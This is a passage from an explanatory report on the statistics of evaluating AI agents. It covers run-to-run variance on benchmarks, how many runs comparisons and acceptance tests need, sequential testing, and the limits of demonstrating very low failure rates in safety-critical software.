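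The share of tasks that changed band over the five runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shares would rise with more runs, because a task that an agent solves 95% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one failure in five runs and a larger chance in ten.

The percentages are also noisy. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, including all 50 of the others, the same Sonnet agent changed band on only 25.3%. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks should have varied in the 50-task runs, but 23 did. The researchers report both results and point out that a verdict from five runs is itself a sample. The order of the five agents is therefore uncertain, but even at the lowest figure, about one task in six gave mixed results.

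Among tasks whose repeats varied, those with a recorded pass scored lower on the repeats than in the recorded run, by 0.12 to 0.31 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with a recorded failure scored higher, by 0.27 to 0.67. This is expected, because by chance a single sweep includes some passes on tasks the agent usually fails and some failures on tasks it usually passes. The two effects cancel over all the tasks, and the average change was 0.03 or less for every agent. A single sweep can therefore give nearly the right score but an unreliable list of solved tasks.

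In the 87-task experiment, Sonnet's variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs, for an intraclass correlation of 0.78. The variation between runs was concentrated in a few tasks. The median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that changed band. Sonnet solved 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five.

Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether each recorded pass should count. They re-ran the task's own grader on the saved output, traced the answer's values to something the agent had computed or read, compared the agent's final message with the result, and checked that all five repeats fell in the same band. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 passed all four checks. Only 20 failed the repeat check, so most of the 65 rejections had other causes, and the 19-in-84 figure does not measure run-to-run variation.

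In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task about annotating genetic variants, but five repeat runs scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The agent had also copied its answer from the prompt, although the task required it to compute the value. These two problems were unrelated, and only the repeats could have revealed the instability.

Repeating runs mattered more on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark, which resembles a coding agent's work more closely. The researchers took five runs per task from public leaderboard entries for five agents, so they did not control the harnesses or settings. Between 27% and 42% of the 66 tasks switched between pass and fail. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were not repeated in all five runs, which was the most common reason for rejecting a pass. For Claude Fable 5.1, a strong recent model, 21 of 43 recorded passes did not hold up.

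For a task picked at random from those an agent passed in a single run, the probability that another run succeeds is pass^2 divided by pass@1. It is 100% for Agent A and 60% for Agent B.

In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on 107 operations research tasks, in which an agent has to write code that solves problems such as vehicle routing and staff scheduling. They report enough detail to work out what a single run hides.

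| Difficulty | Tasks | Pass@1 | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 | 71% |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 | 66% |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 | 29% |

The last column follows from the counts, which determine how many tasks the agent solved once, twice and three times. The agent solved few of the hard tasks, and mostly by luck. The percentages are rough because there were only three runs per task, particularly for the hard tasks, where they rest on 14 successes. But a team that picked the agent's most impressive solutions from one sweep and expected the same quality again would often be disappointed.

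### Stability near the ceiling

An experiment with desktop software gives a very different impression. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate ordinary programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. It ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on each of 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Pass@1 was 87.2% and pass@5 was 88.0%, so four extra attempts at each task added less than one percentage point.

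The agent solved 42 tasks in all five runs and two tasks in four of the five. It never solved the other six. On the 44 tasks it solved at least once, it failed twice in 220 attempts. On a scale with partial credit, four of the five runs scored 91.6% and the other scored 87.6%.

The agent took different routes even when the result was the same. On a spreadsheet task to tidy a column of film titles, all five runs earned full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions. The longest run entered separate formulas for successive rows, while the shortest filled the whole column at once.

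The $p(1-p)$ term explains most of the difference from the other studies. It is largest, 0.25, for a task that the agent solves half the time, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, with the same decline toward zero. Only tasks in the middle range contribute much variation. GPT-6 Astra had almost none of these on OSWorld, where two tasks produced all the variation in its pass rate.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) tested the model GLM-5.1 on *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants from the software company Explyt. They paired each of 16 Java programming scenarios with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude, and ran the model five times on each of the 32 combinations. They deliberately chose a mid-range model, expecting it to complete many scenarios but still be inconsistent enough to expose variation. It passed the automatic checks in all five runs on 15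 combinations, failed in all five on one, and gave mixed results on the other 16.

The benchmark's overall quality index showed almost none of this variation. It averages the pass rate with five scores from a language model that reviews the whole session, and its standard deviation over the five sweeps was only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. The counts for the 32 combinations imply that the pass rate alone would have a standard deviation of about 6 points between sweeps. A team that saw only the index could easily miss that half of its scenarios were unpredictable.

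The table compares pass rates for the agents whose studies reported enough runs to calculate them.

| Agent and tasks | Study | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam | Sediqin and colleagues | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview, 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Bjarnason and colleagues | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
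| GLM-5.1, 32 combinations from AgentLens | Podivilov and colleagues | 72.5% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 tasks from OSWorld | Aggarwal and colleagues | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

Pass@1 alone does not determine the other two columns. GLM-5.1 had a higher pass@1 than Devstral-2 but a slightly lower pass^5, because more of its tasks had intermediate pass rates. Pass^k can be no higher than pass@1 and no lower than pass@1 raised to the power $k$. Agents A and B are at these two limits. For an agent with a pass@1 of 96%, about what the leaders score on SWE-bench Verified, pass^5 must lie between 82% and 96%. Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, so the standard deviation between sweeps of 500 tasks cannot exceed 0.9 points.

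The newest models are not always steady. About half of the Terminal-Bench passes recorded for Claude Fable 5.1, also a recent model, failed to repeat, though that benchmark still had many tasks the model could solve only sometimes. Sediqin and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, where 38% of tasks changed band for Opus 5.5 and 22% for Opus 5. Because a model's steadiness can depend on the tasks, a team needs repeated runs on its own kind of work.

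A change in the surrounding software can affect how consistently a model completes the same set of tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated their experiment with a faster connection between GPT-6 Astra and the desktop, and screenshots sometimes arrived before a program had finished responding to a click. The number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five, although pass@1 barely changed.

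Difficulty labels are a poor guide to which tasks will give varying results. GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, and Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, although they had thought the middle level might be the least consistent. The $p(1-p)$ argument concerns the agent's own success rate on each task, whereas the GAIA levels reflect how much reasoning and how many tools a question needs. An agent that averages 50% on one level may solve the same half of the questions every time, in which case its results on that level don't vary at all. A team has to run the agent repeatedly to find the tasks on which it is unreliable.

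## How many runs a comparison or an acceptance threshold needs

Telling two agents apart takes more runs the closer they are in performance, and showing that one agent meets a required success rate takes more runs the closer that rate is to 100%. The calculations are short, and most long predate coding agents.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose a team runs two agents on the same benchmark $n$ times each and compares their average scores. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of $s$ from run to run, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. The usual convention is to treat a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations, because two equally good agents would differ by that much only 5% of the time.

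A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard deviations would clear this bar only half the time, since the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test. If $d$ is the smallest gain the team cares about, then

$$n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

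where $z_1$ is 1.96 and $z_2$ is 0.84.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median $s$ of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. With that value, the formula gives 8.8 for a 2-point gain and 35.3 for a 1-point gain, so the team needs 9 and 36 sweeps of each agent, respectively. On 500 tasks, 36 sweeps of two agents is 36,000 runs, more than half the number they collected for their whole study. At their lowest standard deviation, 0.7 points, a 1-point gain would take 8 sweeps of each agent, and at their highest, 1.8 points, it would take 51.

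The formula assumes that sweep scores are normally distributed and that the team already knows $s$. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 sets of ten sweeps for normality, and 11 were consistent with it, although ten scores can reveal only large departures from normality. A team that has to estimate $s$ from the same sweeps needs about one more sweep of each agent.

A comparison based on one sweep of each agent can mislead even when it finds a significant difference. With $s$ at 1.5 points, the observed gap has to exceed 4.2 points to be significant. A true 2-point gain would produce a gap that large only about 15% of the time, and the measured gain would then be more than twice the true one. Jarmak points out that significant estimates from weak experiments tend to be exaggerated.

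In a five-task comparison using Jarmak's own evaluation tool, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. One task, with a gap of 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the difference shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the gap on that task disappeared.

The number of runs needed on one benchmark cannot be assumed to be enough on another. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents running on open-weight models. On its task, detecting a model upgrade needed about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart on a single model needed between 39 and 113. The ranking of the agents also reversed between models, so a result for one pairing of agent and model may not hold for another.

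### Comparing task by task

The figures of 9 and 36 sweeps apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks. A team usually wants to know which agent would do better on other tasks of the same kind, so the choice of tasks adds a second source of random variation.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set and recommends comparing models question by question. If two agents attempt the same $n$ tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

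$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the agents' scores on a task. The covariance is positive when both agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones. Subtracting the scores task by task removes this shared difficulty. An analysis that looks only at the two averages leaves it in and overstates the uncertainty.

Suppose two agents each score about 60% in one sweep of the same 500 tasks. If we treat their scores as unrelated samples, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 6.1 points. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, pairing them task by task halves the variance and reduces the margin to 4.3 points. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce the margin by the same amount, but pairing needs no extra runs.

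For pass-or-fail results, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If agent A alone solves 25 tasks of a 500-task benchmark and agent B alone solves 15, A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. Two equally good agents would split 40 such tasks at least this unevenly about 15% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better. A 12-to-2 split gives the same 10-task lead but is much stronger evidence, because equally good agents would split 14 tasks at least that unevenly only about 1.3% of the time.

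Run-to-run variation also causes disagreements. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two of its sweeps would give different results on about 110 of the 500 tasks. Repeating the runs and comparing each task's average success rate reduces this noise.

Pairing works only if both agents face the same task, with the same code version, dependencies, permissions, time limits and scoring. Jarmak found a flaw in one of her own designs, where one arm of the experiment altered the repository before the agent saw it and the other did not, so tasks with the same name differed between the arms. Pairing also needs results for each task, so a reader who has only two published averages cannot do it.

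### More tasks or more runs

A team with a fixed budget can run many tasks once or fewer tasks several times. Let $B$ be the variance between tasks and $W$ the variance between runs of the same task. With $N$ tasks and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{B}{N}+\frac{W}{NK}$$

More runs per task shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

The table gives the standard error of the average score, which is the square root of the formula above, for several designs. It uses the variances from Sediqin and colleagues' 87-task results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs.

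| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 87 tasks, one run each | 87 | 4.6 points |
| 87 tasks, five runs each | 435 | 4.2 points |
| 87 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 435 tasks, one run each | 435 | 2.1 points |

Running the 87 tasks five times costs five times as much as running them once but makes the average only slightly more precise. Spending the same money on 435 different tasks would cut the standard error by more than half.

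Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, $1+(K-1)r$, where $r$ is the intraclass correlation. With $r$ at 0.78 and five runs per task, the design effect is 4.12. Dividing 435 runs by 4.12 gives about 106, so the 435 runs provide about as much information about the average as 106 independent runs would. An analyst who treated all 435 as independent would report a standard error about half its true size.

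*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for benchmarks that can generate new tasks by rewriting existing ones without changing their meaning. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate is most precise when each run uses a new variant.

That advice assumes new tasks are free. A good coding task needs a real problem, a working environment and tests that someone has checked, so it can cost far more than a run. If a task costs $c_t$ to prepare and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per task is

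$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

If preparing a task costs 50 times as much as running it, the Sonnet figures give a $K$ of about 3.7, which rounds to four runs per task. A team that also wants to measure pass^k has to repeat its runs in any case.

Repeated runs help more when a team compares two agents task by task. Pairing removes much of the variance between tasks, so the variance between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Miller works through an example with 198 questions, evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 after correcting an error in the covariance term. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would require the same number of answers and reduce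 the smallest detectable difference to about 4.1 points.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce the number of runs needed. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100%. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single sweep is the same as before, and repeating the sweep no longer reduces it.

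Issues from the same software project resemble each other more than issues from different projects, so they also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the similarity between related questions tripled the standard error. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results to see how far a team could shorten a benchmark. Too many comparisons between agents remained undecided with 75% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the number fell below the study's target with 90%, which covered more of the projects.

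### Accepting an agent after a run of successes

An acceptance test compares one agent with a fixed requirement. Suppose a team will accept an agent only if it succeeds at least 95% of the time on a certain kind of task. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

An agent that fails 5% of the time would complete 58 runs without a failure 5.1% of the time and 59 runs 4.8% of the time. A worse agent would do so less often. After 59 successes in 59 runs, the team can therefore claim a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a requirement of 90% needs 29 successes in a row, and a requirement of 99% needs 299. Safety functions often have to meet far stricter limits, and cutting the allowed failure rate by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many tests.

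Allowing for a failure makes the test longer. If the team decides in advance to accept one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

At a failure rate of 5%, this sum first drops below 5% at 93 runs. Two allowed failures need 124 runs.

A longer test is less likely to reject a good agent. An agent with a true success rate of 99% easily meets the requirement, but it has only a 55% chance of passing the shortest test, which is 59 runs without a failure. It has a 76% chance of passing a test that allows one failure in 93 runs.

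The 59 runs should come from 59 tasks chosen at random from the kind of work the agent will do. Running 12 tasks five times each gives 60 runs, but at an intraclass correlation of 0.78 those runs carry about as much information as 15 independent runs.

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, show that a few successes establish little. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to write a C++ function for adaptive cruise control, which sets a car's throttle and brakes to keep its distance from the car ahead. The software sent the code back to the model until it had the right structure, compiled, passed static analysis against automotive coding rules, and passed its unit tests. This took 16.3 iterations on average, about half of them on the unit tests. The model did not see the details of failed unit tests, so that it could not write code to fit the tests.

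Kirchner and Knoll ran the whole process three times and tested the three resulting functions in a driving simulator, where the car ahead behaved at random. All three kept about 10 meters from that car, mostly between 8 and 12, and none braked harder than the limit of 5 meters per second squared. They conclude that their method enables automatic code generation "while ensuring compliance with safety-critical requirements".

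For the method as a whole, this is three successes in three runs. Solving $(1-p)^3 = 0.05$ gives a $p$ of 0.63, so a method that produced a bad function 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of this result. The real failure rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 5% would take 59 complete runs without a failure. The simulator tests give stronger evidence about the three finished functions, since each function encountered many situations on its drive.

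### Stopping early with a sequential test

A fixed test of 59 runs wastes money on an agent that fails five times at the start. In a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Before the first run, it chooses a success rate it considers good, one it considers bad, and how often it is willing to be wrong about each.

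Suppose 90% is good and 80% is bad, and the team accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one. The test tracks how much more likely the results so far would be from an agent at 80% than from one at 90%. This ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 80/90, or 8/9, and a failure multiplies it by 20/10, or 2. The stopping limits come from the error rates:

- The team accepts the agent when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105.
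- It rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18.
- Otherwise it runs the agent again.

The team can accept an agent after 20 straight successes, when the ratio falls to 0.095 (it is 0.107 after 19). The team can reject an agent after five straight failures, when the ratio reaches 32 (it is 16 after four). Each failure cancels out about six successes. The earliest the team can accept an agent with one failure is after 26 runs, and with two failures after 33.

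An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% or exactly 80% needs about 54 runs on average, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. Agents that are much better or much worse finish sooner, and those between the two rates take longest. An agent at 85% needs about 80 runs on average, and the test accepts it about half the time.

Accepting an agent in this way supports a weaker claim than 59 straight successes do. Twenty successes in 20 runs only rule out, at 95% confidence, success rates below about 86%. A team that needs a success rate of at least 95% has to set its good and bad rates higher, which makes the test longer.

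### Looking too often

Wald's limits account for the team checking the results after every run, which an ordinary significance test does not. A team that compares two equally good agents once, at the 5% significance level, has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference. If it checks at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

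The ratio in Wald's test is safe to check after every run. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, the ratio's expected value after the next run equals its current value, since 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. With this property, a ratio that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever reaching 18. The risk of rejecting a good agent is therefore at most about 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. The same argument limits the risk of accepting a bad one to about 10.5%.

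Rerunning a failed test until it passes also invalidates the guarantee. An agent that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-run test. If the team starts again after every failed attempt, the chance of passing is 22% within five attempts and 39% within ten. The final record of 59 straight successes looks the same as one from a first attempt. The calculation is valid only if it includes the failed attempts, because they are also evidence about the agent.

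A team may need to repeat a run that crashed because a server was down. It can do so safely if it decides beforehand which events count as infrastructure failures and records every one. If it decides only after seeing a run fail, it will tend to keep successes and discard failures. For the same reason, Jarmak advises writing down the rule for promoting a release before the comparison begins.

Bayesian methods treat repeated looks at the results differently. They start with a probability distribution for the agent's success rate and update it with each result. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough. Its approach relies on the principle that the updated distribution depends on the starting distribution and the data, not on the reason for stopping. The tasks have to be in random order, because an evaluation that begins with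 the easy ones would stop on an estimate that is too high. Failed batches are part of the data and have to be kept. A team that has promised to accept bad agents no more than 10% of the time still has to work out how often its stopping rule would do so.

Early stopping has practical drawbacks too. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that some sequential methods assume independent results, and that the stopping point can change from one evaluation to the next. Two teams testing the same agent may therefore report different numbers of runs and different estimates. Early stopping also saves less as the decision gets harder, according to *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make model evaluations cheaper.

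### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Software tests normally report a pass or a fail, but a short series of agent runs may not support either. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that adds a third verdict. The tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

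Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 45 successes in 50 runs, the interval goes from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 90 successes in 100 runs, because the lower limit is only about 83%. After 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower limit is just above 85% and the agent passes.

If a team extends a test from 50 runs to 100 and then to 200 because the earlier verdicts were inconclusive, it is repeatedly checking an interval designed to be checked once. Allowing an inconclusive verdict keeps the team from reading too much into a short test, but the team still needs a sequential rule if it plans to add runs until it gets an answer. AgentAssay includes Wald's sequential test for this purpose.

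The tool applies similar logic when it checks whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. It reports a failure only if the drop is statistically significant and large enough to matter. If it finds no significant drop, it reports a pass only if the test had enough power to detect one. Without that condition, a team could pass any new version by running very few tests.

Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 trials with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation) and cost $227. A fixed-sample test used 100 trials, while the sequential test stopped after 22.

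This is close to the best saving the method can achieve, because every agent in that comparison passed all its trials. With no failures, every trial moves the ratio toward acceptance, so the test stopped after 22 trials every time. The comparison did not show how many trials the test needs when an agent fails occasionally, or whether it detects an agent that has become worse. Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately introduced regressions. In a worked example with the same 90% and 80% rates as above, the report gives an average of 34 trials for an agent at 80%, but its own formula gives about 54.

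AgentAssay is a technical report by a single author, and its three scenarios are much simpler than repairing a large codebase. Its trials averaged 106 to 561 output tokens, depending on the model, whereas a coding agent may work through dozens of steps on one issue. The same statistical rules apply to longer runs, but each run costs more. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

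Testing many scenarios also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 50 independent scenarios has a 5% chance of failing a good agent, the agent will fail at least one of them 92% of the time. AgentAssay therefore requires stronger evidence before it reports a failure in any one scenario. The most extreme of 50 results counts as a failure only if a good agent would produce a result that extreme at most 0.1% of the time, instead of 5%.

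Jarmak describes a simpler release test. A team keeps a small set of its own past tasks and requires each new version of the agent to solve every task in all of $k$ runs. This rule is sensitive to errors in the checks. With 20 tasks and five runs of each, a perfect agent would pass only 37% of the time if the checker wrongly rejected 1% of correct patches. A team can allow a few failures, but it has to choose the number before the runs begin.

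## Demonstrating low failure rates in safety-critical software by testing

Once an agent has written a program and its code is frozen, the team can test it like any other program. The arithmetic is the same as in the 59-run acceptance test, except that the team counts demands on the software instead of runs of the agent. The targets are far stricter. A reactor's shutdown software may have to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and a flight-control function less than once in a billion hours. Testing can support a claim that software meets the first target, but no team could finish a test long enough to do so for the second.

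### Why a fixed program has a failure probability

The randomness in a frozen program's failures comes from the inputs it receives (see the first section). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some software experts used to reject this idea and call a probability of failure meaningless for software.

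Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency, treat every possible input as a point in a space. A faulty program fails every time on some of these points and never on the others. The operational profile gives each possible demand a probability of being the next to arrive. If $\pi(d)$ is that probability for demand $d$, and $F$ is the set of demands on which the program fails, then the probability of failure on demand is

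$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{d \in F} \pi(d)$$

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses the protection software of a nuclear reactor, where a demand is a sequence of sensor readings that should make the software shut the reactor down. The profile gave a probability for each scenario, such as a pipe break that leaks coolant, and probabilities for the details within a scenario, such as the size and location of the break. To create a test, the testers drew a scenario and then its details.

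Software that works continuously, such as a flight-control program, has no separate demands, so engineers give its failure rate per hour of operation.

The same code can have a different failure probability in a different setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, and it broke up within a minute of its launch in 1996. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite this as a case where a small change in operational profile had catastrophic results.

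### Finding faults and measuring reliability

Testers use debug testing to find faults, so they pick cases that seem likely to break the program, such as extreme values or unusual combinations. They use operational testing to estimate how often the program will fail in use, so they must draw cases from the operational profile, in which each case has the probability it would have in service. Even a long record of passed debug tests can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the cases weren't chosen according to how often they occur in use.

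The two kinds of testing also find different faults. Strigini and Littlewood define the size of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly chosen demand, and sizes vary enormously. In an analysis published in 1984, E. N. Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults in several large systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one fault that causes a failure every month improves reliability as much as removing 60,000 of these rare ones. Debug testing can therefore produce a long list of fixes and hardly change how often the software fails.

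Operational testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures first, which makes it efficient early on. For one AT&T telephone system, Strigini and Littlewood report that 20% of the faults caused 95% of the failures. Customers reported a tenth as many problems as with the previous major release, although AT&T had introduced other quality measures at the same time.

As a team finds and fixes faults, each further gain in reliability takes proportionally more testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the testing of a command-and-control system in which the team fixed each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the updated estimate.

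The rare faults Adams found still matter for the strictest targets. A single fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years has a rate of about 2.3 failures in 100 million hours, which is 23 times too high for a limit of one in a billion hours. Operational testing would almost certainly miss such a fault.

### How much failure-free testing a target needs

By the zero-failure rule from the previous section, demonstrating a small failure limit $p$ takes about $3/p$ successes in a row at 95% confidence and about $4.6/p$ at 99%. At 95% confidence, a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 30,000 failure-free demands, and a limit of one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy of the software.

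The limit of one in a billion comes from rules for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. Those rules formally exclude software faults from the calculation, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that a limit derived from an analysis of risk should cover every cause. The limit is not excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Some other limits are stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours.

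IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. It sets separate limits for functions that act only on demand and those that work continuously. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, worked out the failure-free record that each level implies.

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% | Failures per hour, below | Hours at 95% confidence | Hours at 99% |
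|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

By Ladkin's figures, even SIL 1 takes 34 years of continuous running on one copy, and SIL 4 takes 34,000. A table in the standard's Annex D, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives figures ten times as large at 95% confidence. Each level covers a band of failure rates, and the annex uses the lowest rate in the band while Ladkin uses the highest. Software at the high end of the band still belongs to the level, so running it for the time Ladkin gives is enough to claim that level.

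Ladkin adds that these limits in the standard apply only to random failures of whole safety functions, which always include some hardware. The standard classes software failures as systematic and gives software no numerical limit of its own. A team that tests its software against the table is therefore applying the limits by analogy.

### The argument that testing cannot reach the strictest targets

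Two papers published in 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. This is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour, and means one failure every 10 billion hours on average. A team that ran one copy until it failed would wait about 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would also give only a crude estimate of the rate.

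Butler and Finelli then ask whether a team could save time by fixing faults and extrapolating. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures seen so far and predicts the failure rate of the latest version. They fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. With ten inputs a second, the flight target allows about 3 failures in $10^{15}$ inputs. According to the model, the program would reach that level after 23 fixes, but waiting for the 23rd fault to cause a failure would alone take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

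Nor can redundant versions of a program get around the problem, because showing that they fail independently takes just as much testing.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service and can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same target would need only about 1.3 years of testing. This helps with protection systems, which are rarely needed, but not with flight-control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

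### Even odds after a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a test without failures. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour, and the software has run for $t_0$ hours without one. An assessor with no prior knowledge might treat every value of $\lambda$ as equally likely at the start. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives $\lambda$ the probability density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over that density:

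$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free, and about 1 chance in 1,000 that the next million will be.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic to assume the assessor starts out knowing nothing about the software. They therefore work backward, asking how confident an assessor must be before a 1,000-hour test to finish it with even odds that the software will survive a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor must already have given it a 46% chance of surviving that long. Their other solutions require even more initial confidence. A test this short adds almost no confidence in so strong a claim, so the confidence has to come from another source.

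One possible source is the developer's record. If all $n$ systems built with a method have succeeded, an assessor who began without an opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes that is 92%, leaving an 8% chance that the next system misses its target. Success here means that each earlier system actually met the ultra-high target, and few organizations have the evidence to show that.

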